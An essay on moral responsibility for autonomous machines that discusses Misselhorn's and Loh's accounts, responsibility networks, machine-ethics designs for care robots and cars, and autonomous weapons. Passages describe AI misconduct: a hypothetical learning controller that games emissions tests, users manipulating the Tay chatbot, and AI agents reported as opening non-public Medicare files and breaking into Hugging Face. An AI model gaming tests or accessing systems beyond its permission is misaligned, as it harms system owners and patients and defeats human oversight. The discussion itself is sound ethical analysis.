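This last objection differs from the others because, if the programmers deserve a large part of the responsibility, it has been assigned to the wrong people rather than disappeared. Misselhorn cannot use the same case to show both that the programmers are mainly responsible and that nobody is. The first claim fits a weapon whose fault the programmers could have found, and the second fits one whose fault nobody could have found.

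People can take on liability, the duty to pay or to put things right, with a signature. A father who guarantees his daughter's rent has to pay if she does not, although he has done nothing wrong. Blame depends on what a person intended, knew and could control, so nobody can take it on by signing. The operator's name and duty number are useful if they settle who will appear before the inquiry, but they cannot make her guilty of a mistake she had no chance to notice.

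An operator's confirmation can sometimes have value. The captain of an airliner accepts responsibility for an aircraft that other people built and serviced, and relies on its instruments. This works fairly well because the captain has long training, several independent instruments and the right to refuse to take off. An operator with the same advantages could bear real responsibility.

### Loh's five questions

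Misselhorn asks whether a given party meets the conditions for responsibility, while Loh (2017), in *Verantwortung und Roboterethik*, begins by asking what a statement about responsibility has to contain. Loh understands responsibility as the ability to answer for something, a meaning reflected in the German word *Verantwortung*, which contains *Antwort* ("answer"). Rain is responsible for a wet street only metaphorically, since it cannot explain itself.

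Responsibility is a fairly young concept. The word appeared in France in the thirteenth century and in Germany in the seventeenth, but thinkers began to use it systematically only in the nineteenth, which Loh connects with the Industrial Revolution. When many people and several levels of a hierarchy stand between an action and its effect, simply ascribing guilt and duty is no longer enough, and the concept of responsibility helps to sort out such cases. A machine that acts on its own adds another intermediary.

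Loh finds five elements in every complete ascription of responsibility and illustrates them with a theft. The thief is the *subject*, who has to answer for the theft, the *object*. The judge is the *authority* to whom the thief answers. The person who lost the property is the *addressee*, because of whom there is something to answer for. The criminal code provides the *norms*, which determine whether the thief did wrong and make this a case of criminal responsibility. Alfred Schütz, whom Loh credits with the first explicit analysis of this kind, identified only the object and the authority, and others have proposed up to seven elements.

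The object of responsibility can lie in the past or the future. "Humans are responsible for climate change" may mean that they have to answer for the damage so far or that they have to limit further damage. The same ambiguity arises with machines, so even if no one is responsible for what a machine has done, someone may still be responsible for what it does next. After the minibus has hit the pedestrian, for example, the manufacturer may not be to blame for the death, but it certainly has to prevent the next one.

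According to Loh, a subject of responsibility needs communication, autonomy and judgement, the three groups of capacities that Bareis found too easy to meet. Loh speaks of communication instead of language because people who cannot speak can still answer for what they do. Loh does not list free will as a separate condition, though most writers on responsibility, including Misselhorn, do. Loh regards freedom at most as a prerequisite of the ability to act, and thinks that knowledge, awareness of context, personhood and influence already cover the kind of self-determination that matters.

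If responsibility requires free will, a system without free will has none, however well it explains its decisions. On Loh's account, responsibility comes in degrees, like the capacities it requires, so future machines might have some. In *Responsibility and Robot Ethics*, Loh imagines very complex machines that relate to their makers much as almost grown-up children relate to their parents. After an accident, such a machine's responsibility might reduce its makers' responsibility but never remove it.

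### The car in the responsibility network

For the present, Loh turns to situations in which people feel certain that someone must be responsible but cannot find a single party with all the capacities that responsibility requires. Loh calls these situations "responsibility networks", a term from the philosopher Christian Neuhäuser, who, Loh notes, did not define it in more detail. The basic rule is that each party is responsible to the extent that it has the required capacities. Such networks are enormous and combine several kinds of responsibility, and the same party often holds different positions in different responsibilities. Loh's examples include climate change, the global financial system and road traffic, which is the one Loh works out.

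The parties in road traffic include drivers, owners, manufacturers, programmers, lawyers, driving instructors, pedestrians and the general public. None of them could answer for road traffic as a whole, so Loh divides it into smaller objects of responsibility, such as getting people from one place to another safely and quickly, designing pleasant streets, and preparing children and young drivers for the moral demands of traffic. The following table shows what three responsibilities involving self-driving cars might look like. The parties are Loh's, and the other entries are illustrations.

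| Subject | Object | Authority | Addressee | Norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | how the car reacts to cyclists | a court | cyclists | product liability law |
| Owner | the condition of the car's sensors | vehicle inspectors | everyone on the road | traffic regulations |
| Driving instructor | what learners know about self-driving cars | the instructor's conscience | the learners | moral norms |

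The car is an object of responsibility. The programmer answers for its behaviour and the owner for its condition. It cannot be the subject, because Loh classes it as only an operational agent and several humans are better qualified. It also cannot be the authority, since an authority needs the same capacities as a subject. The court may use the car's camera footage to see what happened, but the judges have to decide what follows from it.

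Loh thinks the car might also be an addressee. This is possible because an addressee needs no capacities, and even a norm can be one. But it is not obvious what would make the car one. The owner has to keep the sensors clean for the sake of the people the car might otherwise run over, not for the car's sake. If a vandal smashes the sensors, the natural addressee is the owner. The car would be an addressee only if its own value gave people a reason to treat it well, and Loh grants it only instrumental value.

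A pedestrian's position in the network can change. Cyclists and pedestrians are addressees of the programmer's responsibility, but a pedestrian who steps into the road while looking at a phone is the subject of another responsibility. The network can include both, so no one has to choose a single culprit. Similarly, Erik Wölm's chapter in the collection edited by Rath and colleagues, whose title translates as "Why my car will never be solely to blame", considers how far autonomous technical agents might bear part of the responsibility.

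It is less clear that the network closes Sparrow's gap. Loh's basic rule makes each party responsible according to its capacities, which include knowledge and influence. The programmers could not know about the minibus's fault, and the passengers could not influence the bus. Their responsibility for this death is therefore close to zero, and even many such shares add up to little.

Loh's second rule is that if a machine lacks the capacities, its designers and users bear the responsibility, at least as long as humans are the only genuine moral agents. This fills the gap, but it conflicts with the first rule if it makes people responsible for what they could neither know nor influence. Reading the second rule as a rule about liability and future precautions removes the conflict. The minibus company would then have to compensate the family and correct the fault, but it would not be guilty of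 the death.

The network is most useful where responsibility exists but is hard to find. An investigator who asks only "Who caused the crash?" may stop at the software, but will find more people who are responsible by asking separately about the sensors, the training of the passengers and the layout of the junction. Their shares of responsibility don't have to add up to a fixed total, just as neither of two men who push a car off a cliff together is only half to blame.

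### Responsibility in relations

Inclusive thinkers go further than Loh, whose network still allocates responsibilities to parties. They hold that responsibility arises only in the interaction between humans and nonhumans, and that the whole arrangement carries it. They see the self-sufficient individual who acts alone as a social, legal and political fiction, though perhaps a necessary one. Hanson, with his example of the murderers and the car, speaks of "joint responsibility" and wants to understand the acting subject more as a verb than as a noun.

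Loh accepts that people may still call individuals responsible for what they do and that circumstances do not excuse everything, but holds that anyone assessing a person's actions must take the circumstances into account. In this moderate form, the view is hard to dispute. For example, a court judging a tired lorry driver should also consider the delivery schedule.

The bolder form of the relational view is hard to reconcile with a doubt Loh raises in the same article, before turning to the inclusive approaches. Loh doubts that the concept of responsibility can serve its main purpose, bringing order to confusing situations, if nobody names a responsible subject. Saying "the whole arrangement is responsible" describes the confusion without reducing it. A judge cannot order an arrangement of drivers, sensors and kerbstones to pay damages, and holding a kerbstone responsible will not change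 its future behaviour. The relational view is a good reminder to look beyond the driver, but when somebody has to answer for what happened, it needs the separate positions in Loh's table.

### Should the word "agent" be for humans only?

Some critics think that calling machines agents at all makes it harder to find the humans who are responsible. Fritz and Brandt (2019), in *Verteilte Moral in Zeiten von KI?* ("distributed morality in times of AI?"), want to reserve "agent" and "moral agent" for humans. They criticize Luciano Floridi, Deborah Johnson and Peter-Paul Verbeek, who write in English, but their objection also concerns the German accounts.

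Floridi counts anything as an agent if it appears interactive, autonomous and adaptive from a suitable distance, and as a moral agent if its actions also have morally good or bad effects. A spam filter behaves well as long as it sorts a certain percentage of messages correctly. If it fails, people can hold it accountable by repairing, disconnecting or deleting it, without holding it responsible.

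Fritz and Brandt reply that floods have bad effects too, so this use of "moral" adds very little information about the source of the harm. They do not see why repairing a spam filter requires calling it an agent. They also fear that a theory that treats responsibility as secondary will lead people to excuse designers and users too quickly.

Floridi anticipated part of this criticism. He answers that a moral agent without responsibility seems pointless only to those who think the only task of ethics is to find who is responsible. Fritz and Brandt agree that ethics has other tasks, such as helping the victims. But they point out that ethicists can do these tasks without calling a machine a moral agent, since they may examine any link in a chain of events, whether or not it is an agent.

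Fritz and Brandt are less critical of Johnson's latest model, which she developed with Mario Verdicchio. In this model, a user delegates a goal, a designer builds a device to achieve it, and the device contributes the causal power. Only humans have intentions, so anyone looking for the responsible party has to trace the chain back to a human. Fritz and Brandt object only to Johnson's term "causal agency" for what the device contributes, and suggest a neutral word such as "factor".

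Fritz and Brandt test the theories on the diesel emissions scandal. An electronic control unit recognised when a car was undergoing an official emissions test and cleaned the exhaust more thoroughly than on the road. In Johnson's terms, the manufacturer's managers wanted the car to pass, the supplier built a suitable unit, and the unit made the car pass. Even Floridi would not call this unit a moral agent, because it could not change its own rules. He would have to call it one if it had used machine learning to find its own way of passing the test. Fritz and Brandt concede that Johnson's model explains less in such a case, and that it would be desirable to have a positive description of what the learning system does.

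Misselhorn can answer the charge that the label "moral agent" is empty better than Floridi can, because her use of it picks out a real difference between machines. For her, a moral agent has to process moral information, whatever its effects. A flood, a spam filter and the diesel unit do not do this. The diesel unit registered wheel rotation and engine temperature, but nothing about harm to people's lungs.

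The charge that the label obscures responsibility is more serious, because her "agency without responsibility" sounds much like Floridi's formula. But Sparrow's responsibility gap does not depend on the label. It would remain if a newspaper wrote that a "factor" rather than an "agent" hit the pedestrian, because the programmers still did not intend the death and could not foresee or prevent it. Conversely, the diesel scandal would leave no gap even if everyone called the control unit an agent, because the people who built and used it knew what it was for.

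The same holds for the version of the unit that learns. Suppose engineers tell a learning system to get the car through the test using as little fuel as possible, and it discovers, without being told to cheat, that it can save fuel by cleaning the exhaust only during tests. Whether the engineers are to blame depends on whether they could have expected this, and after the diesel scandal they could hardly say that the trick was unheard of. Judging them requires knowing what the system was able to find out and do, and describing it as a functional agent provides that kind of information.

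This answers the logical part of Fritz and Brandt's objection but not the psychological part. A company may well find it easier to say "our agent made a mistake" than "our product had a fault", and customers may well accept it. Experiments could test whether they do. If they do, lawyers and journalists would have a good reason to avoid the word "agent", even if philosophers keep it. The objection applies more strongly to Loh than to Misselhorn, because Loh allows that a machine might one day partly excuse its makers, which is just what Fritz and Brandt fear. A manufacturer would have a strong incentive to claim that its product had almost reached that stage.

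### Is the debate a diversion?

Matthias Rath raises a related suspicion about the whole discussion. In the title of his chapter in the collection on machine ethics, he asks whether the ability of artificial "moral agents" to bear responsibility is a *Problemanzeige* (a sign of a real problem) or an *Ablenkungsmanöver* (a diversion). In their introduction, Rath and colleagues summarise the question as whether people are falling for a problem that only seems to be metaethical, that is, about the foundations of morality.

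In the introduction, Rath and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from its conversations with users and soon produced fascist and antisemitic statements. They ask who was responsible: the programmers, who had paid too little attention to the risk; the users, who deliberately manipulated Tay to find its limits; or Tay itself. Debating whether a chatbot can be guilty of antisemitism may leave less time for examining what the programmers and users did, which would suit a company that had released the chatbot without adequate safeguards.

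But whether Tay is responsible can be settled quickly. Tay does not meet Misselhorn's conditions for responsibility, and Loh also holds that existing systems are not responsible. The inquiry then turns to the humans, where Misselhorn's argument about the gap begins. A short inquiry into Tay therefore does not divert attention from the programmers. It would if people left the question open indefinitely, or if a legislature gave machines a legal personality that shielded their makers. Loh reported in 2019 that the European Parliament was working on a status of "electronic persons" for some robots. The suspicion of a diversion is reasonable there, because a robot without money of its own cannot compensate anyone.

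### The Medicare files

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In October the company answered for this at a parliamentary hearing. None of the philosophers discussed above had such a case to consider, but their accounts imply fairly definite answers about who is responsible.

On Misselhorn's account, the agent bears no responsibility, however capable it was. Whether anyone else does depends on Sparrow's conditions. If a person had told the agent to access the files, the first condition would fail and that person would be to blame. If nobody had, responsibility would depend on whether OpenAI could have foreseen that an agent with internet access might open things it was not supposed to, and whether anyone could have stopped it. The company need not have foreseen that Medicare in particular would be affected.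 If somebody had approved the agent's steps with a click, Misselhorn would ask whether that person could see which files it was about to open and had time to refuse.

Loh's five questions give a fuller picture. The subject is OpenAI, a collective whose members must divide the responsibility among themselves. The object is the opening of the files, and the agent appears only as part of it, like the car. The authority is the hearing. The addressees are the body that runs the portal and, if the files concerned them, the patients. The norms depend on the authority, since a parliament mainly applies political standards, while a court would apply the law and might reach a different verdict. The network also contains other subjects, such as the people who secured the portal and whoever set the agent's task.

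An inclusive thinker would consider the agent, the portal and the people together, and would probably be the first to ask the worthwhile question of why a visitor could open non-public files at all. But members of a parliament can question only the people, because the agent and the portal cannot answer.

Fritz and Brandt would prefer to say that OpenAI's *software* opened the files. They would then trace the chain back to people, mostly the same ones as Misselhorn and Loh would reach. Johnson's model fits this case less well than it fit the diesel scandal, where user, designer and device all worked towards the same goal. Unless somebody wanted the files, no human had the goal of opening them, and an investigator would have to find out how the software came to pursue that goal.

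The hearing also counts a little against Rath's suspicion, because the company had to answer even though the whole industry calls such systems agents. But a company can answer every question and still deny blame by saying it could not have known. This defence gets weaker with every incident. In July, a month after the incident with the files in Australia, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. If the company already knew by then what had happened on the Medicare portal, it could no longer say it had no warning that its agents might enter systems they had no permission to enter.

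## Which decisions may be left to a functional moral agent?

A company can answer for what its agents do, but it can also keep certain decisions from them, and Misselhorn thinks it often should. She holds that machines can make moral decisions in a functional sense, but argues that nobody should let them decide whom to kill. These views are compatible because being able to make a decision is different from being allowed to make it. The reliability of a machine's moral decisions depends partly on how its builders gave it moral capacities, because each method has its own weakness.

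### Three ways to build in morality

In a top-down system, programmers write moral principles into the software, which applies them to particular cases. *Machine Ethics in Care* (Misselhorn, 2024) describes the inference: if an action is wrong when it has a certain feature, and this action has that feature, then this action is wrong. The machine acts on the conclusion at once because it has no weakness of will or self-interest.

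Loh describes the main difficulty as a dilemma. A single abstract principle, such as Kant's categorical imperative, cannot conflict with other rules, but a machine may be unable to use it to decide what to do when a patient refuses her tablets. Concrete rules such as "prevent illness" and "respect refusals" are easier to apply, but they conflict when she refuses.

Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, two pioneers of machine ethics, tried to settle such conflicts with numbers. Their care software scores each option by how well it fulfils the duties to avoid harm, to do good and to respect the patient's autonomy. In an early version the scores run from −2 to +2. As Misselhorn states a later version of the rule, option A is preferable to option B if at least one of these conditions holds, where each difference is A's score minus B's:

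- The difference in avoiding harm is at least 1.
- The difference in benefit is at least 3.
- The differences are at least −1 for harm, −3 for benefit and −1 for autonomy.

Suppose a patient skips a vitamin tablet and so misses a small benefit but comes to no harm. Telling the doctor might score 0 for harm, +1 for benefit and −1 for autonomy, while keeping quiet might score 0, −1 and +1. Telling the doctor then scores only 2 points higher on benefit and 2 points lower on autonomy. This meets none of the conditions, so the machine keeps quiet.

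But suppose the machine has to decide whether to wake an exhausted patient for her medicine. Letting her sleep scores 0 for harm and −1 for benefit, while waking her scores −1 for harm and +2 for benefit. The first condition favours letting her sleep and the second favours waking her, so the rule in this form ranks each option above the other. Loh expects concrete rules to produce this kind of conflict.

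A bottom-up system learns from examples or from trial and error. In the evolutionary variant that Loh describes, slightly different programs judge a moral case. Those that solve it satisfactorily are recombined and given further cases. Other researchers model the system's learning on the way children grow into a community. Such systems may handle cases that no rule covers, but it is hard to tell when they have learned enough or how they reached a verdict. This is partly why Misselhorn would confine them to the laboratory.

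Hybrid methods combine a fixed framework of values with learning, and Anthropic's honesty training resembles them. Misselhorn thinks the best method depends on what the machine is for. But a hybrid system does not remove the disagreement about values, because somebody still has to choose the framework.

The vacuum cleaner that spares ladybirds is a simple top-down system. Bendel reports in *Das LADYBIRD-Projekt* (2019) that three business informatics students built it under his direction in 2017. They used prefabricated modules, adapted a decision tree from his earlier work and wrote its rules in Java. The small mobile robot recognised ladybirds or similar objects and paused its work while they were there. Misselhorn describes the kill button for spiders as a feature of the prototype, but Bendel mentions such a button only as a possible addition. An alternative would be a "moral menu" that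 let owners adjust the machine's morality.

Loh's dilemma does not arise for Bendel's robot vacuum cleaner because there is nothing to weigh against the ladybird. Robophilosophy's *Robots that Spare Animals* describes a later prototype from his university that works in much the same way, a lawn mower with a thermal imaging camera that stops when it detects a hedgehog. Leaving these decisions to a machine is fairly harmless. If the vacuum cleaner mistakes a red bead for a ladybird, for example, the cleaning is only slightly delayed.

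### A care system that learns its user's values

Mistakes matter more in elder care, for which Misselhorn has designed a hybrid system. In *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot* (2019), she criticises the Andersons for relying on the moral intuitions of ethics experts. She also finds their three duties too coarse, since they do not distinguish physical health from mental well-being and leave out values such as privacy and dignity. She considers their rule rigid because it ignores how much a value matters to the individual patient.

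This criticism is based on what the philosopher John Rawls called reasonable pluralism, the idea that free and rational people will continue to disagree about moral questions. Misselhorn infers that a panel of experts has no authority to decide how a competent adult should live in her own home.

She takes her framework from the capabilities approach of Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen, which lists what people need to flourish, such as bodily health and the chance to form their own idea of a good life. She then proposes four steps:

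1. Researchers ask people in need of care which values matter to them. They also discuss the answers with them, because some old people have come to believe that they deserve very little.
2. The researchers write everyday scenarios in which these values conflict. For example, should the system report a user's medical data to a hospital if she values both her health and her privacy?
3. Programmers translate the scenarios into a form that software can process.
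4. The user says what she would want in each scenario, and the system builds a profile of how she ranks her values.

If Frau Vogel ranks autonomy high and worries little about her health, the system will interrupt her less than it would an anxious user. After the training phase, it keeps learning from her feedback on whether its decisions were right. In the 2024 article, Misselhorn calls such a system a "moral avatar", an extension of the user's own moral character, and requires that users be able to override it at any time. It should also check whether it is working properly and switch itself off if it becomes unsafe.

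Misselhorn intends the system for people who are too frail to live at home without help but can still make basic decisions about their lives. This excludes people with advanced dementia, and she did not design it for care homes. She also insists that nobody should have to accept care from a machine, and that such systems must not leave old people isolated.

The system remains a proposal. Misselhorn called her plan a roadmap in 2019, and the 2024 article reports no trial with users. So nobody knows how well people's answers to scenarios would predict what they want when the situation arises.

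This matters because an override helps only a user who can use it. Misselhorn defends the avatar partly by saying that it decides where users cannot, for example by reminding them of medicine they are about to forget. If Frau Vogel lies unconscious on the kitchen floor, the system has only her profile to go by, which works rather like a living will. But she may have ranked autonomy high because reminders annoyed her, without considering how long she would want to lie there before somebody came.

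### A moral profile for the driver

Loh proposed a similar procedure for self-driving cars in 2017. In Loh's example, children jump into the road and the car calculates that it cannot stop in time. If it brakes in its lane, it will probably kill or badly injure them, while swerving into oncoming traffic or down a slope would kill at least the driver. Loh thinks nobody has yet found a solution that satisfies all our moral intuitions. Loh concludes that manufacturers should not build in a standard reaction, because this would interfere with the driver's autonomy.

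Drivers would instead set up a moral profile beforehand, perhaps with a questionnaire, and store it on an electronic key or a smartphone. The manufacturer would be responsible for making the car work properly and obey the traffic rules, and the driver for moral decisions that those rules do not cover, even when not steering. Loh also wants the programmers to be trained in ethics, so that they can anticipate such situations and record their customers' convictions reliably.

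Misselhorn rejects this use of an owner's values. Her care system deals with one user, whereas a car affects many people who never agreed to its settings. She is right, because a driver's autonomy gives her authority over her own life but not over the lives of children in the road. Loh could answer that human drivers already make such choices, but Loh also points out that a human driver in this situation reacts by reflex, whereas the car follows instructions given in advance. Calmly choosing "protect the driver" beforehand is different from swerving in terror. A law could allow profiles but limit them to settings that shift risk towards the driver.

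Misselhorn prefers generally binding law for decisions in public spaces. But while one person might choose to save a child instead of an old man, a law that made every car sacrifice the old would discriminate by age. Some authors suggest that the car should choose at random. Misselhorn objects that one option may well be better in the particular situation, and that drawing lots fails to respect the value of a human life.

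### No duty to kill in war

Ronald Arkin's ethics module for autonomous weapons is meant to follow the rules of war. The weapon must tell legitimate targets from civilians, attack only for a military advantage, keep suffering to a minimum and use proportionate means. Arkin expects machines to obey these rules better than soldiers do and so to save lives. Misselhorn's main objection does not depend on whether he is right about that. For the sake of argument she accepts that killing in war can be permissible, and instead attacks a further condition in his design, that the weapon may kill only where it is morally obligatory. Misselhorn's argument runs roughly as follows:

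1. The law of war permits some killing but does not directly create a duty to kill. Arkin seems to think that a permissible killing becomes a duty if it is militarily necessary.
2. Military necessity comes in degrees. Arkin distinguishes five, and weighs them against the expected harm to civilians.
3. A duty based on military necessity would therefore come in degrees too.
4. But duties are strict and unconditional, so they do not come in degrees.
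5. So there is no moral duty to kill in war, and a soldier who may kill may also refrain.
6. Somebody must therefore decide whether to kill and answer for the decision, and this has to be a human.

Arkin's own example is an attack on an enemy convoy. Misselhorn points out that whether such an attack is necessary depends partly on its chances of success, and that destroying one convoy will hardly decide a war.

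The third step is doubtful. Fever comes in degrees, but a nurse can have a strict duty to call the doctor once a patient's temperature passes 39.5 °C. Arkin could likewise say that the duty to attack begins at the fourth degree of necessity. The fourth step is also disputed. W. D. Ross, whose ethics the Andersons adapted, held that ordinary duties can outweigh one another, so a duty need not be unconditional.

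Even if military necessity creates no duty to kill, the need to protect others might. Suppose a soldier guarding a village can stop gunmen from massacring its inhabitants only by shooting them. Misselhorn herself sees far greater moral pressure to kill a hostage-taker, if nothing else will free the hostage, than to kill in self-defence. It would be strange if that pressure disappeared in war. Her argument may well cover the convoy, but it does not show that there is never a duty to kill in war.

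Even if nobody has a duty to do something, a further premise is needed to conclude that the decision to do it may not be left to a machine. People often let machines decide optional matters, such as which day a robot vacuum cleaner cleans. In her paper for the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, Misselhorn adds that the permission to kill in war only suspends the general prohibition on killing in a particular situation. Killing therefore needs a justification that cleaning does not, which is a good reason to require that a human make the decision and answer for it.

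It is less clear that a human has to decide about every target. A commander who sends a weapon to destroy every tank in a valley within the next hour might say that she has already made the decision and the weapon merely carries it out. An artillery officer does not choose each victim individually either. Misselhorn wants a human to decide to kill a *particular* person, but the absence of a duty does not by itself show that this is required.

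Leveringhaus's argument about the naked soldier fills this gap better, because a human on the spot can spare a man whose situation the commander did not foresee when giving a general order. Misselhorn considers her own argument the most fundamental, since mercy would be misplaced if the soldier had a strict duty to shoot. Her argument removes this obstacle, but it does not replace Leveringhaus's argument, because her case against letting machines select individual victims still relies on the value of a human's ability to refrain from shooting.

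### Three guidelines and the self-driving car

Misselhorn draws three guidelines from the wider debate:

1. Moral machines should promote human autonomy and not interfere with it.
2. Artificial systems should not make decisions about the life and death of humans.
3. Humans must always take responsibility in a substantial sense.

The first counts against a service robot that refuses to bring an old man another glass of wine because it is bad for him. The third is meant to prevent responsibility gaps.

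The second guideline has consequences for cars as well as weapons. To minimise the harm in an unavoidable collision, engineers would have to write a cost function, a formula that rates how bad each possible outcome is and so in effect determines whom the car should hit. Misselhorn compares this to defining legitimate targets for a weapon, and says it assumes a moral duty to injure or kill innocent people to prevent something worse.

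She sees a conflict with a 2006 ruling of the German Constitutional Court, which found that shooting down a hijacked passenger plane that terrorists intend to use as a weapon violates the human dignity of the passengers. Some lawyers reply that there are degrees of wrong. They hold that killing innocent people remains unlawful, but that there is still a duty to destroy as few lives as possible.

Misselhorn answers that the victims would then keep a right to defend themselves, so one person would have a duty to do what another had a right to prevent. She thinks this fits badly with the unconditional character of duties. But duties and rights can conflict in this way, as when a prosecutor has a duty to bring a charge that the accused has a right to defeat. The court's concern for dignity is a stronger reason to reject such formulas than this supposed contradiction.

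Misselhorn does not infer that all self-driving cars are impermissible. A car may give human life priority over property and animals, for instance. But a ban on every decision that affects life and death would be impossible to follow, because even the distance a car keeps from cyclists affects who is likely to die. Misselhorn warns that technical settings can favour passengers over more vulnerable road users without anyone saying so. The guideline makes more sense as a ban on selecting victims and a requirement that manufacturers disclose how their settings distribute risk.

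Her care system also needs this narrower reading. One of her standard questions is how long the system should wait before calling for help when the user has stopped moving. If the user has had a stroke, the answer may determine whether they survive. Misselhorn can say that the system is following the user's own values, not choosing between the lives of others. That distinction is reasonable, but it means that an inaccurate profile could lead to the user's death.

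### Should machines have moral capacities at all?

In a 2019 article, Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins criticised the usual reasons for building artificial moral agents. Misselhorn cites the article as an example of complete rejection of such agents. She examines many of these reasons herself and finds several weak.

One argument for building moral machines is that autonomous machines will inevitably face moral situations and so need moral capacities. Misselhorn replies that this is true only if people use such machines in those situations, and they can decide not to. Another argument is that moral machines will earn the public's trust. She thinks people can at most rely on a machine, because trust involves the possibility of feeling betrayed, and only a responsible being can betray anyone.

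A third reason is that moral machines could prevent people from misusing them. Misselhorn gives the example of a woman who has had a few drinks at home and tries to escape from a violent partner by car. The car detects alcohol on her breath and does not start. Letting drivers override the lock would help her but defeat the purpose of the lock.

She therefore agrees with the critics on many points, and even calls a moratorium on selling artificial moral agents reasonable while the main objections remain unanswered. Her doubts about a moratorium are partly practical. Because algorithms are often trade secrets, a manufacturer could sell a car that makes moral decisions without describing it as a moral agent.

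Misselhorn disagrees with complete refusal because of cases such as elder care. A machine built only for safety would avoid every health risk, even when its user would prefer to be left alone. She argues that a care machine must be able to weigh safety against other values. Critics worry that people will lose their moral skills if machines decide for them. In the article on the moral avatar, Misselhorn replies that answering the scenarios exercises those skills, and that the avatar does not take over decisions the user would otherwise make.

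A critic can accept that values conflict in care but doubt that the machine must learn to weigh them. Frau Vogel's old reminder robot had a switch for "health first" or "peace first". She set it herself, could see the setting, and did not have to reveal her values to anyone. A learning system could adapt to many more situations, but it would be harder to understand and could misjudge her. Misselhorn would need a trial with users to show that the avatar serves people like Frau Vogel better than a few well-chosen switches.
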